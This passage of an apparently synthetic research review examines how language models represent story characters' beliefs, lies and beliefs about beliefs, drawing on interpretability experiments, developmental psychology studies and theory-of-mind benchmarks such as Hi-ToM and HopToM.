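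Stated and derived beliefs differ in how the value reaches the slot. When Steele and colleagues changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, the answer about her belief switched in about 99 per cent of cases. When they added a sentence about who saw what to a text that had already stated a belief, the answer stayed the same in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. They infer that a stated belief goes into the slot directly and that a derived belief arrives through a lookback. They acknowledge that the claim about derived beliefs rests on changes to the text, since they have not located the derivation in any attention head.

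Earlier models were known to be weak at inferring what a character believes from what the character saw. In *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024), models did worse on false beliefs than on true ones even when they were given a correct account of what each character had perceived.

Steele and colleagues tested what happens when the two routes disagree, using GPT-4o-mini, whose activations they could not examine. Their stories stated a character's belief about an object's colour, then had someone paint the object another colour. The model gave the new colour 91 per cent of the time when the character saw this happen, and kept the stated colour 84 per cent of the time when the character didn't. When the text repeated the original belief after the painting, the model always gave the original colour. The model therefore neither always gave the latest colour nor always treated what the character saw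 as overriding a stated belief.

### Pictures, dreams and hypotheticals

A cup that is red now may have been blue yesterday, or may be blue in a painting or a dream. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that language treats all of these cases alike, by opening a "mental space" in which the cup has its own properties. Formal semanticists treat the cases separately because they follow different logical rules. Suppose Tom believes the ring is in the vase, and the vase is the oldest object in the house. It doesn't follow that Tom believes the ring is in the oldest object in the house.

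Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested which view fits language models better. They found a subspace that controlled the answer for one kind of context, such as "if things were different, the flower would be white", and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs and past times. In three models of about 3 billion parameters, it moved the answer in roughly 79 to 92 per cent of cases, against 28 to 38 per cent for a random subspace. They then rescaled these figures so that 0 meant no better than the random subspace and 1 meant full control. They had decided beforehand that 0.7 would count as one shared mechanism. Pythia averaged 0.89, Qwen 0.73 and Falcon3 0.71. Qwen and Falcon3 only just passed, and their individual runs went as low as 0.67 and 0.66.

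This transfer alone doesn't show that the contexts share a router, because a subspace that simply held the colour would also transfer from hypotheticals to beliefs, as the value slot does from beliefs to facts. An anchor in a different colour can distinguish the two explanations. Steele and colleagues report this control for paintings, where the result favoured a router. Model size is also a concern. In their study of belief, a 3-billion-parameter model could not reliably keep a belief apart from a conflicting fact even with solved examples, so models of that size may not be the best ones for studying how belief is marked.

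They also tested whether belief is distinct from the other contexts, using probes that identify which context a value belonged to. The probes transferred well within four broad groups of contexts, with accuracies of 0.89 to 0.92, and less well between groups, at 0.53 to 0.76. Belief was no further from hypotheticals than from anything else. It was closest to reported speech, but the evidence for this is limited because that group had only two kinds of context.

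If this is right, the model may mark Tom's belief about the vase only as a version of events that differs from the actual one, much as it would mark a painting of the ring in the vase. That would be enough to answer most questions about Tom correctly, and it would help explain why an outdated bus timetable is a useful control for a false-belief test. But shared machinery doesn't prove that the model has no additional marking for states of mind. None of the experiments tested whether models follow the logical rule in the example of the oldest object, where beliefs and pictures might differ.

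A state of mind should also guide what a person does, but the companion study suggests that changing a fact a model reports may not change the answers that depend on it. In one test, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In the Qwen model, one subspace fully controlled the reported colour but had no effect on the answer about who should get the object. A different subspace fully controlled that answer and changed the reported colour in only 32 per cent of cases. The split was less clean in Falcon3. The text did not involve anyone's beliefs, but an intervention in Tom's story might similarly change the model's answer about where he thinks the ring is without changing its answer about where he will look.

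### Being told something false

Steele and colleagues tested beliefs that the narrator states and beliefs that the model must derive from what a character can see. A belief produced by a spoken lie fits neither category. When Mara tells Tom that the ring is in the vase, the text gives the location, as it does for a stated belief, but the model must still work out whether Tom trusts Mara and therefore believes her.

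*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how people attribute beliefs, gives an example in which a friend tells Sam to disregard the label on a container before she reads it. Her belief then depends on the friend's credibility, not on which information came last. A system that doesn't represent credibility has to rely on something else, such as the most recent or most noticeable information.

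Tests of testimony have mostly looked at models' answers. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 22,000 beliefs held by characters in 895 short stories. Each belief is labelled by its source, such as testimony, perception, memory or inference, and by its context, which can be deceptive. The best accuracy at assigning these labels was 86 per cent. Models were much worse at extracting the right beliefs from a story, and had particular trouble with which character had access to which information. The benchmark scores only what a model writes, so it doesn't show how the model arrived at a correct label.

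In other research, the language model itself hears the testimony. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives a model an estimate from a source whose earlier reports were accurate either 95 or 55 per cent of the time. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews related work, including a large test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. It notes that such studies mostly measure answers, accuracy or a single probability. A model's own readiness to accept a claim also differs from its record of what Tom accepts. No known study examines how a model internally represents a belief, true or false, that a character forms from being told something.

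Such a study could use existing methods and start from the pair of stories suggested in the previous section, which differ only in whether Tom trusts Mara. If the model still answers "vase" about Tom when he doubts her, it is treating her words as if the narrator had stated his belief. If the answer changes, researchers could compare the internal route by which the model reaches Tom's belief with the one it uses for beliefs based on sight. Steele and colleagues found that, in Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on one route in one kind of context steered the same route in another kind of context at 88 per cent of its range, and the other route at 72 per cent. Most of that difference came from the derived beliefs. So if the model derives beliefs from sight and from hearing in the same way, a subspace trained on what characters saw should work especially well on what Tom heard.

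Because belief and reported speech are so close, a model may represent Mara's lie ("Mara said the ring is in the vase") much as it represents Tom's false belief ("Tom believes the ring is in the vase"). Steele and colleagues leave open whether any two such contexts have separate routers. They found separate routers for a person's past and present beliefs, but their search looked for whatever distinguished the two, so it was likely to find some difference.

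The doubted lie would be a good test of this because the ring is in the tin, Mara said it was in the vase, and Tom still thinks it is in the drawer. Researchers could end the story with "Tom thinks the ring is in the" and copy in the router from an anchor in which someone says something about another object. If speech has its own router, the answer should change from "drawer" to "vase". If speech and belief share a router, the copy should not shift the answer toward "vase".

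## The deceiver's own knowledge

To mislead Tom about the ring, Mara needs her own belief about where it is. In most stories of deception, the deceiver's belief is correct, so it is hard to tell whether a model's activity reflects what the deceiver believes or what is true in the story.

### Ninety per cent without Mara

Suppose a researcher writes 100 stories in which Mara tries to mislead Tom, and in ten of them she is wrong about where the ring is. A probe that detects only the ring's location will be right about her belief in the other 90, so it scores 90 per cent without using any information about her. It scores zero on the ten mistaken stories, so the researcher should report those separately. Ten stories are also too few, because a probe that chose at random between two places would get eight or more of them right about one time in twenty.

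The labels in existing studies have the same weakness. When Noor sees the milk swap, her label in Zhu and colleagues' data equals the oracle label for both statements. The coworker who swaps the milk also knows what is in the pitcher, but he has no label. Zhu and colleagues interpret the oracle signal as the model's own belief about the story. In a story with an informed deceiver, the same signal would also match the deceiver's belief.

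### When the lie turns out to be true

The mistaken liar story avoids this problem. Mara believes the ring is in the tin and tells Tom it is in the vase to mislead him, but Lena has secretly put it in the vase. When asked where Mara thinks the ring is, a model will answer "tin" if it tracks her belief and "vase" if it treats her as knowing the ring's real location.

Wimmer and Perner used this situation in their 1983 paper, whose abstract appears in the *Theory of Mind* entry of PsychTable, a catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations. Children aged three to nine began with the ordinary false-belief task, in two sketches. When asked where the protagonist would look, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the old place in both sketches, compared with 57 per cent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of the six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains few of the errors,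 since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the old place in only about 20 per cent of cases.

In the next part of the sketches, the protagonist wanted either to deceive an antagonist or to tell a friend the truth, and the children had to work out where he would send each of them. The right answers depended on the protagonist's own false belief.

| Where the child thinks the protagonist believes the object is | Where he would send his friend | Where he would send his antagonist |
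|---|---|---|
| The old place (correct) | old place | new place |
| The new place, where it really is | new place | old place |

The protagonist's lie therefore sends his antagonist straight to the object. Children who had correctly said where the protagonist would look also answered both of these questions correctly 85 per cent of the time, whatever their age. Both questions are needed because a child or a language model could answer the one about the antagonist correctly just by giving the object's real location, which is the wrong answer to the one about the friend.

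These children heard a story that stated what the protagonist intended. Another group had to infer a deceptive plan from a conflict between two characters and one character's convenient remark. Four- to five-year-olds correctly called the remark a lie 28 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for five- to six-year-olds. This second task is harder to interpret as a test of belief, because the child also has to work out why the character spoke.

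Jean-Paul Sartre's short story "The Wall" has the same twist. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner awaiting execution in the Spanish Civil War, believes that his comrade Ramón Gris is hiding at his cousins' house. To make fools of his captors, he tells them that Gris is in the cemetery. But Gris has quarrelled with his cousins and moved to the cemetery, where the soldiers find and kill him.

Many philosophers conclude that Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. Others, including Thomas Carson, hold that a lie must be false, so Ibbieta only tried to lie. The disagreement is about the word "lie", and both sides can agree on what Ibbieta believed and was trying to do. For research on models, a false statement is a poor marker of an attempt to deceive, because a detector that flagged false statements would miss Ibbieta's and flag every honest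 mistake.

### Knowing, being right and being there

Mara knows where the ring is in the lie story, but in the mistaken liar story she only thinks she does. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper on belief in language models, describes knowledge as a belief that is true and especially well supported, and notes that philosophers have long disputed the details. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a true and justified belief can fall short of knowledge, for instance when it is true by luck.

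A model might also use a simpler rule, that a character knows where something is if she was in the room when it last moved. The stories below, which all begin with Mara putting the ring in the tin, separate presence, true belief and knowledge.

| What happens next | Was Mara in the room at the last move? | Where does she believe the ring is? | Is she right? | Does she know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
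| Nothing | yes | tin | yes | yes |
| Lena moves it to the vase while Mara is out | no | tin | no | no |
| Lena moves it to the vase while Mara is asleep in her chair | yes | tin | no | no |
| Lena moves it to the vase while Mara is out, then tells her | no | vase | yes | yes |
| Lena moves it to the vase and back while Mara is out | no | tin | yes | disputed |

Some psychologists think young children follow a rule of this kind. In *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs Until Age 6 or 7* (Neuroscience News), the psychologist William Fabricius argues that young children tie knowing to the present situation and overlook memory. Maxi would be right to look for his chocolate bar in the blue box where he put it, but these children say he will look in the green one. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) dispute this explanation because children's difficulty with such true-belief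 tasks disappeared after changes to the task. A useful control for language models would be a true-belief story in which Mara leaves the room, nothing moves, and she comes back. A model that treats every absence as a source of error will get her belief wrong.

There is better evidence that one can track knowledge without being able to track false belief. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) found that chimpanzees distinguished knowledge from ignorance in others but did not understand false belief, while six-year-old children understood both. The two abilities are harder to separate in an experiment from Zaitchik-Samet's *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (1989). In one skit, Big Bird secretly hides his cookies in a shoebox so that Cookie Monster won't eat them all. Thirty preschoolers saw this skit and a similar one, and answered separate questions about knowledge and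 belief.

| Mean age of group | "Does Cookie Monster know where the cookies are now?" | "Where does Cookie Monster think the cookies are?" |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 35% correct | 20% correct |
| 4.0 | 90% correct | 80% correct |
| 4.9 | 100% correct | 100% correct |

The question about knowledge looks slightly easier, but the type of question made no statistically reliable difference, and each group had only ten children. All the children could say where the cookies really were. Big Bird, the deceiver, was right about the facts, and the children were not asked what he believed. If they had been, they could have answered by naming the shoebox.

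People can also be wrong about their own knowledge. Perner describes a story that he and Deborrah Howes used in 1992, in which John puts chocolates on one shelf and a third person moves them to another while John is away. John thinks he knows where they are, and so does his friend Mary. Mara is in John's position in the mistaken liar. She doesn't know where the ring is but thinks she does, so she can choose a place she believes is wrong.

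### A probe for knowledge is easier to fool

A researcher might train a probe on whether Mara knows a statement instead of on whether she believes it. Let $o$ be 1 if the statement is true and $b$ be 1 if Mara believes it. Setting lucky cases aside, the label for knowledge is

$$k = o \times b.$$

Mara is mistaken in ten of the 100 stories. Each story comes with two statements, one naming the tin and one naming the vase. When Mara is mistaken, she knows neither statement, because she believes the false one and doesn't believe the true one. In each of those ten stories, a probe that tracks only the facts therefore makes two errors about what she believes but only one about what she knows. Its overall score is 90 per cent on belief and 95 per cent on knowledge.

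If Mara is mistaken in half the stories, the facts probe's accuracy falls to 50 per cent on belief but only to 75 per cent on knowledge. A probe that always answered "she doesn't know" would also score 75 per cent, since Mara would know only a quarter of the statements. A linear probe given both $o$ and $b$ could predict knowledge perfectly by answering "yes" whenever $o + b > 1.5$. So even a perfect score would not show that the model represents knowledge as anything more than a belief and a fact that happen to match. Only stories in which Mara is right by luck could show that, and people may disagree on how to label them.

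The wording of the test also matters. In the mistaken liar story, "tin" correctly completes "Mara thinks the ring is in the", but no word correctly completes "Mara knows the ring is in the", because the ring isn't in the tin and she doesn't know it is in the vase. Asking whether Mara knows where the ring is avoids this problem, since the answer is yes or no.

### How models handle "knows" and "believes"

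Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 language models on 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge, and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. In one task, a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. The correct answer is yes, even when the belief is false. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one and tended to correct the user instead.

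When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that...", the gap almost vanished for the newer models, whose accuracy fell by 1.6 per cent, but the older models' accuracy still fell by 15.5 per cent. This is encouraging for questions about Mara, who is also a third person. But the beliefs in this test concerned general facts, which a model may know from training, whereas it can learn where the ring is only from the story. Even the "newer" models go back as far as GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

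Suzgun and colleagues concluded that most of the models lacked a robust grasp of the rule that one can know only what is true. A model without that rule might say that Mara knows the ring is in the tin, even after reading that Lena moved it.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for the cause of the failure on false beliefs. They asked ten openly available models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", using 1,000 statements, half of them false. They tested 18 expressions of belief by changing "believe" to phrases such as "am certain". With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true statements than on false ones. The gap was 49 points with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points lower on true statements than on false ones.

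They trace the failure to task confusion, in which the models check whether a statement is true when asked only whether the user believes it. When their written reasoning checked the facts, the models answered correctly about false statements 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent when it didn't. This doesn't prove that checking causes the errors, since the prompt could affect both. Changing the instructions gave better evidence. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent when the prompt forbade fact-checking, and fell to 37.2 per cent when the prompt required it. The models could therefore do the task much better than their usual answers suggested.

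If a model made the same mistake with Mara, it would answer a question about her belief with the ring's real location. Only a story in which she is wrong about the location would expose the mistake.

The 18 expressions did not include "know". The closest were expressions of certainty, which models handled especially poorly. The five largest models were right at least 73 per cent of the time when users said they were up to 80 per cent confident in a false statement, but accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, when users claimed 100 per cent confidence. This is possibly because a claim of certainty resembles a claim of knowledge. If someone says "I know that X" and X is false, "no" is the right answer to "Do I know that X?". A model might be wrongly applying that rule to certainty. Adding "know" to the experiment would test this idea.

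Nguyen and Salim also found that all ten models gave false statements a larger share of their attention on questions they got wrong than on questions they got right. The difference was statistically reliable in nine. In Llama 3.1 8B, reducing this attention while the model answered raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent. Accuracy at judging whether the same statements were true fell only from 83 to 80 per cent, so the model had not simply become more inclined to say yes. The other models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. These results link attention to a false statement with failure to acknowledge that someone believes it, in at least one model. They don't show whether "Mara knows" and "Mara believes" produce different activations.

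Steele and colleagues' experiments also leave that question open, because the other verbs they tested their belief router on, "reckons" and "is convinced", can describe false beliefs too. Testing "knows" would reveal more, because a narrator who writes "Mara knows that the ring is in the tin" also tells the reader where the ring is.

### What the evidence supports about an informed character

Prakash and colleagues swapped character IDs inside a model, which could change its answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. This is the clearest internal evidence about characters who know something. However, in those stories, any character who has a belief about a container is right. The experiments therefore show that a model can distinguish characters who know what is in a container from those who don't, as Kaminski and colleagues' chimpanzees could distinguish informed from uninformed individuals.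 They don't show whether the model stores an informed character's belief separately from the fact.

A model might not need a separate record of what Mara, the deceiver, believes. It could record the ring's location once, mark Mara as someone who knows it, and look up the location when asked about her. This would work for every deceiver who is right. It would fail once Lena moved the ring and made Mara's belief false, unless the model then started a separate record for Mara. An experiment on the mistaken liar alone could not show which method the model uses when the liar is right, because a separate record might appear only once Mara is wrong.

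Models can also be wrong about informed characters. In Rivière and colleagues' tests, one model tended to give the old location when asked about the character who had just moved the object. A model that simply assigned the facts to informed characters would not make that error, so that method can't fully explain this model's answers.

### Stories that would separate Mara's belief from the facts

A suitable collection of stories would vary three things independently: where the ring is, where Mara believes it is, and where she says it is. With two possible places, there are eight combinations.

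| The ring is in the | Mara believes it is in the | Mara says it is in the | Kind of story |
|---|---|---|---|
| tin | tin | tin | plain truth |
| tin | tin | vase | lie |
| tin | vase | vase | honest mistake |
| tin | vase | tin | mistaken liar |
| vase | vase | vase | plain truth |
| vase | vase | tin | lie |
| vase | tin | tin | honest mistake |
| vase | tin | vase | mistaken liar |

If the collection has equal numbers of each, a probe that uses only the facts, Mara's words, or both will score 50 per cent on her belief. Her purpose is harder to deal with, because anyone who knows what Mara said and whether she meant to mislead Tom can work out what she believes. With only two places, a liar must name the one she thinks is wrong. A linear probe given only her words and her purpose could reach 75 per cent, for the same reason as in Noor's story, and a nonlinear one could reach 100. A third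 place weakens this shortcut, because a lie would then leave two places where she might think the ring is.

Mara's errors should also have different causes, so that a probe can't succeed just by finding the ring's previous location. In some stories, she should believe a false report about a place where the ring has never been. Tom should doubt her in some of them, so that his belief doesn't always follow her words.

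None of the activation studies discussed so far has used a collection like this, since their stories don't include a deceiver. Wimmer and Perner's sketches contain the essential case, but they were used to test children's answers.

Two stories that differ only in Mara's belief would help with an intervention. Suppose Mara has put the ring in the tin, and Lena falsely claims to have moved it to a jug. In one version Mara believes Lena, and in the other she doesn't. In both, the ring is still in the tin, Mara tells Tom it is in the vase to mislead him, and Tom believes her.

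Researchers could then copy activations from the version where Mara trusts Lena into the version where she doesn't. If the model represents Mara's belief separately, some swap should make it answer "jug" instead of "tin" when asked where she thinks the ring is. The same swap should leave its answers about the real location ("tin") and about Tom ("vase") unchanged. If the answer about the real location also changed to "jug", the swap would have altered the facts of the story as well as Mara's view of them.

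## What the deceiver thinks the victim believes

After Mara tells Tom that the ring is in the vase, her next step depends on whether she thinks he believed her. If she thinks he did, she can leave the ring in the tin; otherwise, she may add a convincing detail or move the ring somewhere safer. A deceiver who didn't keep track of what the victim believes could still say something false, but she couldn't tell whether the lie had worked.

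This second-order belief can matter even if nobody speaks. In the hiding version, Mara doesn't need to lie, because she thinks Tom still believes the ring is in the drawer.

Mara acts on what she thinks Tom believes, even when she is wrong. In the doubted lie, Tom still thinks the ring is in the drawer, but Mara thinks he now believes it is in the vase, so she has no reason to try to deceive him again. A model that tracked only Tom's belief would predict that she tries again.

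### Why a successful lie is a poor test

When the lie works, a model can answer a question about what Mara thinks Tom believes by looking up what Tom believes. Likewise, if a dataset contains only successful lies, a probe that detects Tom's belief will score 100 per cent on what Mara thinks he believes.

The doubted lie has three places in play, so a wrong answer gives some indication of where the model went wrong.

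| Answer about where Mara thinks Tom believes the ring is | What the model may have used |
|---|---|
| tin | the facts, or Mara's own belief |
| drawer | Tom's own belief |
| vase (correct) | Mara's view of Tom's belief, or the place she named aloud |

The last row shows that a model could still answer correctly by just repeating Mara's words. To rule this out, we can add a story in which Tom laughs at Mara's claim but privately decides that she is right. He now believes the ring is in the vase, while she thinks he still believes it is in the drawer. Adding another story, in which the lie fails and Mara knows it, gives all four combinations of where Tom believes the ring is and where Mara thinks he believes it is.

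| Does Tom believe her? | Does Mara think he does? | Where Tom believes the ring is | Where Mara thinks Tom believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | vase | vase |
| no | yes | drawer | vase |
| yes | no | vase | drawer |
| no | no | drawer | drawer |

In all four versions of the story, the ring is in the tin, Mara knows this, and she says it is in the vase. If the collection has equal numbers of each version and pairs every story with one statement about the vase and one about the drawer, a probe that uses only the facts, Mara's words, Tom's belief or any mixture of these will score 50 per cent on what Mara thinks Tom believes.

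A model could still rely on Tom's visible reaction, learning that a nod means "vase" and a laugh means "drawer" without attributing any belief to Mara. So in some stories, Mara should miss his reaction and hear a wrong description of it from Lena.

### A question about two minds with two colours

Steele and colleagues tested second-order belief with a much shorter text. In it, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the text ends with "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The right answer is blue. The two colours appear in random order, and a model that picks one at random scores 50 per cent.

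Base models, which have learned only to continue text, failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters and tended to give the real colour. Models with further training on instructions did better if they were large enough. Steele and colleagues report on their project page that these models were 36 per cent accurate at 3 billion parameters and 91 per cent accurate at 7 to 8 billion. The sharpest contrast was in Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 9 per cent as a base model and 94 per cent after instruction training.

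Steele and colleagues argue that a flaw in the text could not explain this jump, because both versions were given the same text. However, some of the improvement may come from the chat format rather than from training. The preprint reports that the instruction-trained model is at ceiling on this question only in a chat format, and near chance when it has to complete plain text.

The base models also did much better when the prompt walked through the reasoning, with both reaching 100 per cent. A shorter prompt that gave only the two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, produced scores of 99 and 100 per cent. A few solved examples made little difference. With those, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11 per cent and the 14-billion-parameter one 37 per cent, and their answers depended on the order of the clauses. Steele and colleagues conclude that the base models can work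 out a nested belief when cued, and that they failed originally because the prompt did not elicit this ability, but they have not shown that the models can do it without such a cue.

All these results share a weakness: a model can answer the question without tracking what Anna thinks. Her view of Ben's belief is correct, so a model that ignores "Anna thinks" and completes "Ben thinks the cup is" will also answer blue. The two-step prompt doesn't remove this shortcut, because the model can repeat Ben's belief once the first step has brought it up.

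The base models' errors are also ambiguous, because red is both the real colour and what Anna believes. A model that answered red might have reported the real colour, or it might have reported Anna's belief and ignored Ben.

Steele and colleagues repeated the test with a story built like the unseen move. One character puts an object somewhere and leaves, a second character moves it, and the question is what the second thinks the first believes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97 per cent, and GPT-4o and two open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters made no errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had scored 88 per cent on the colours, fell to between 57 and 65 per cent. Its accuracy differed by 60 to 70 points depending on which place the text mentioned first, so it was mostly answering by position. Some models' success therefore survives a change of wording, but the same shortcut is available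 in both stories because Tom's own belief is again the right answer.

### A shared value slot and a separate router

Steele and colleagues also looked for nested belief inside two models. They call these results preliminary and put them in an appendix, partly because each result comes from a single model.

The first experiment examined the value slot, the subspace that holds the colour attributed to a character, whichever character that is. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained to control answers about a character's belief had 90 per cent of its usual effect on answers about second-order belief. A subspace trained on second-order belief had 100 per cent of its usual effect on answers about a character's belief. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model stores a belief about a belief in the same slot as an ordinary belief.

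That conclusion is plausible, but this test could hardly have come out otherwise. If the model ignored Anna and answered about Ben, the two questions would be the same, and a subspace for one would naturally control the other. Even a model that represented Anna's view might show the same transfer, because the slot is also used for true colours. The result counts against a special store for nested beliefs, but it doesn't show that the model represents nested beliefs at all.

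The second experiment is more informative because it used a text with three values, in which the nested belief differs from the first-order one. Steele and colleagues call the text a "deception stimulus", but neither the preprint nor its companion includes the wording. The wording can't be confirmed from the published *Mental Spaces Corpus* (Steele, 2026) either. According to its description, the corpus is not the exact data behind the two papers, and the description mentions three distinct values only for pictures within pictures, such as a painting of a photograph.

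The doubted lie has the structure Steele and colleagues describe, so it can illustrate their method. After "Tom thinks the ring is in the", the right answer is "drawer". As in the experiment with Anna's cup, the researcher copies a small part of an anchor's vector into the question, but this anchor is about what one person thinks another believes. If that part selects the nested version, the answer should change to "vase", where Mara thinks Tom believes the ring is, and not to the value in the anchor.

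Steele and colleagues found a router of this kind for the nested belief in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, when the model was given a few solved examples first. Neither this router nor the one for first-order belief could replace the other, with leakage of 0.00 both ways. The closest directions in their two subspaces were about 70 degrees apart, and the answers never took the anchor's colour. If this holds up, the model has different ways of selecting what the victim believes and what the deceiver thinks the victim believes. Of Steele and colleagues' own experiments on activations, only this one used a text about deception.

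There are several reasons for caution:

- The result about the slot comes from one model and the result about the router from another, so neither model has shown both.
- As with past and present beliefs, the search for a router was likely to find some difference between the two questions.
- For first-order belief, Steele and colleagues also deleted the router and saw the answers collapse. They report no such test for the nested router.
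- Without the wording, nobody can tell whether the nested value was also the one that the deceiver spoke aloud. If it was, the router might select what someone said.

Steele and colleagues report that they could read out an answer to the three-value text only in the 14-billion-parameter model. Several models were nearly perfect on the two-colour question, but this result suggests that such success doesn't carry over to a question that can't be answered from Ben's belief.

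The companion study found the same pattern in cases where no one has a belief about a belief. Three families of models used a separate router for a painting that a character has a belief about, with leakage of at most 0.02. The painting's value went into the usual slot, with a transfer of 0.97 compared with 0.01 for a random subspace. Paintings of photographs and photographs of paintings gave similar results. The nested router may therefore be part of a general method for putting one version of events inside another that is not specific to minds, though it could still give the right answer about Mara and Tom.

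That method may be unreliable when a deceiver is unsure whether a lie has worked, as deceivers often are. Models in the companion study generally kept nested versions apart from simpler ones, but they had trouble with "might". When a text said that someone might believe the cup was blue and also that the person believed it was red, accuracy on the possible belief was 4 to 62 per cent, and the models tended to give the actual colour. A test in which Mara thinks Tom might believe her could therefore fail because of the word "might", even if the model correctly represents her view of Tom.

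### How deep a nested question really is

Longer chains of beliefs have a similar problem. Researchers usually call a question fourth-order if it names four believers, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" But if all four watched the cake's last move and saw each other watching, that one event is enough to answer the question. *Beyond Belief Nesting* therefore counts how many different events the layers of a question depend on, and calls this number the effective order.

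Take the story of the successful lie as three events:

1. Tom puts the ring in the drawer while Mara watches.
2. Mara, alone, moves it to the tin.
3. Mara tells Tom that it is in the vase, and he believes her.

The question "Where does Mara think Tom believes the ring is?" has two layers. The first is Mara's own belief, and the second event is the last one that settles it. The other is Mara's view of Tom's belief, which the third event settles. Because the layers depend on two different events, the effective order is 2. If Tom and Mara had together watched Lena make the last move, one event would settle both layers and the effective order would be 1.

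For a chain of $k$ believers, let $s_j$ be the latest event that settles the belief formed by the first $j$ names. The effective order is the number of different events among them:

$$r = |\{s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k.$$

A question has full effective order when $r = k$. *Beyond Belief Nesting* checked three existing collections of questions at their highest level.

| Collection | Believers named | Mean effective order | Questions with full effective order |
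|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

A fourth collection, MoToMQA, comes from a study that reported adult human performance by language models on higher-order theory of mind. Its levels run from two to six because it counts the person answering as one of the minds in the chain. None of its statements above level three had full effective order. A language model labeled the events in these stories, so this result is less certain than those for the other collections, which were computed from the programs that generated the stories.

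In Hi-ToM, 54 per cent of the lost layers disappeared because a character shared an event with someone earlier in the chain, and another 33 per cent because the events that one character saw and another missed did not change the thing in question. For the remaining 13 per cent, one statement settled several layers at once. A deception test can easily have this last problem. If the narrator writes that Mara thinks Tom believes the ring is in the vase, the model has nothing left to work out.

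The successful lie has full effective order, but it still isn't a good test because the right answer is also Tom's own belief. The study therefore checks separately whether a simpler question has the same answer. The doubted lie passes both checks because its last event still determines what Mara thinks Tom believes, and the answer differs from Tom's belief, Mara's belief and the facts. The study's notation can mark a character who others wrongly think has received some information, which is close to Tom's position here. It doesn't cover degrees of trust, so it couldn't describe a Tom who only partly believes Mara.

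### Deceptive claims in Hi-ToM

Yufan Wu and colleagues introduced the Hi-ToM benchmark in 2023 to test chains of up to four beliefs. According to *Beyond Belief Nesting*, characters in 45 of the benchmark's 120 stories make claims to each other that may be deceptive.

Claims make the questions better tests, especially at second order, the level of Mara's view of Tom.

| Hi-ToM questions | Full effective order, second order | Answer matches a simpler one, second order | Full effective order, fourth order |
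|---|---|---|---|
| Stories without claims | 29.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Stories with claims | 57.8% | 55.6% | 6.7% |

When everyone watches an event, they all form the same belief, but a claim can change one character's belief without changing another's. Even so, in stories with claims, more than half of the second-order questions have the same answer as a simpler question, such as where the object really is.

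Newer models do fairly well on Hi-ToM as a whole. When they wrote out their reasoning, GPT-6 Sol scored 80.3 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 79.8, Gemini 3 Flash 70.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 62.5. These scores cover all levels, including questions about the facts, and the study doesn't report the stories with claims separately, so the scores can't show whether models have become better at following deception. The answer key also has errors, because each question appears twice with different instructions, and the two copies have different official answers for 138 of the 600 questions.

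### Harder questions and lower scores

*Beyond Belief Nesting* presents its own collection, HopToM, whose 1,000 main questions all have full effective order. The researchers chose who would know what before writing each story. One of the ten kinds of situation is deceptive communication, in which one character deliberately gives another false or misleading information to influence what the other believes. Others include secret observation and honest misreports.

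Four recent models answered these questions directly, without extended reasoning. A pilot group of 20 people answered questions about three of the stories.

| Accuracy on HopToM's main questions (%) | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
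| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

At second order, the models averaged 44.6 per cent, far below the near-perfect scores on Steele and colleagues' two-colour question. Shortcuts don't explain the whole gap, because these stories are also longer and the object's apparent location changes several times. The human participants could not reread the stories, so their scores are not a fair benchmark for the models, but they do show how much a shortcut helps. The participants scored 76.7 per cent on second-order control questions, where a simpler route gives the right answer or one event determines both layers of belief.

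The models' scores also depend heavily on how they answer. With extended reasoning, the same four models averaged 60.5 per cent at fourth order, up from 20.0. When Claude Opus 5.5 could choose from seven options, its accuracy on HopToM's narrative stories, including the controls, rose from 34.0 to 92.4 per cent, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2 to 30.0. Options let a model eliminate wrong answers, so a high score with them may overstate how well it understands the story, but low scores without them don't show that the model lacks the information.

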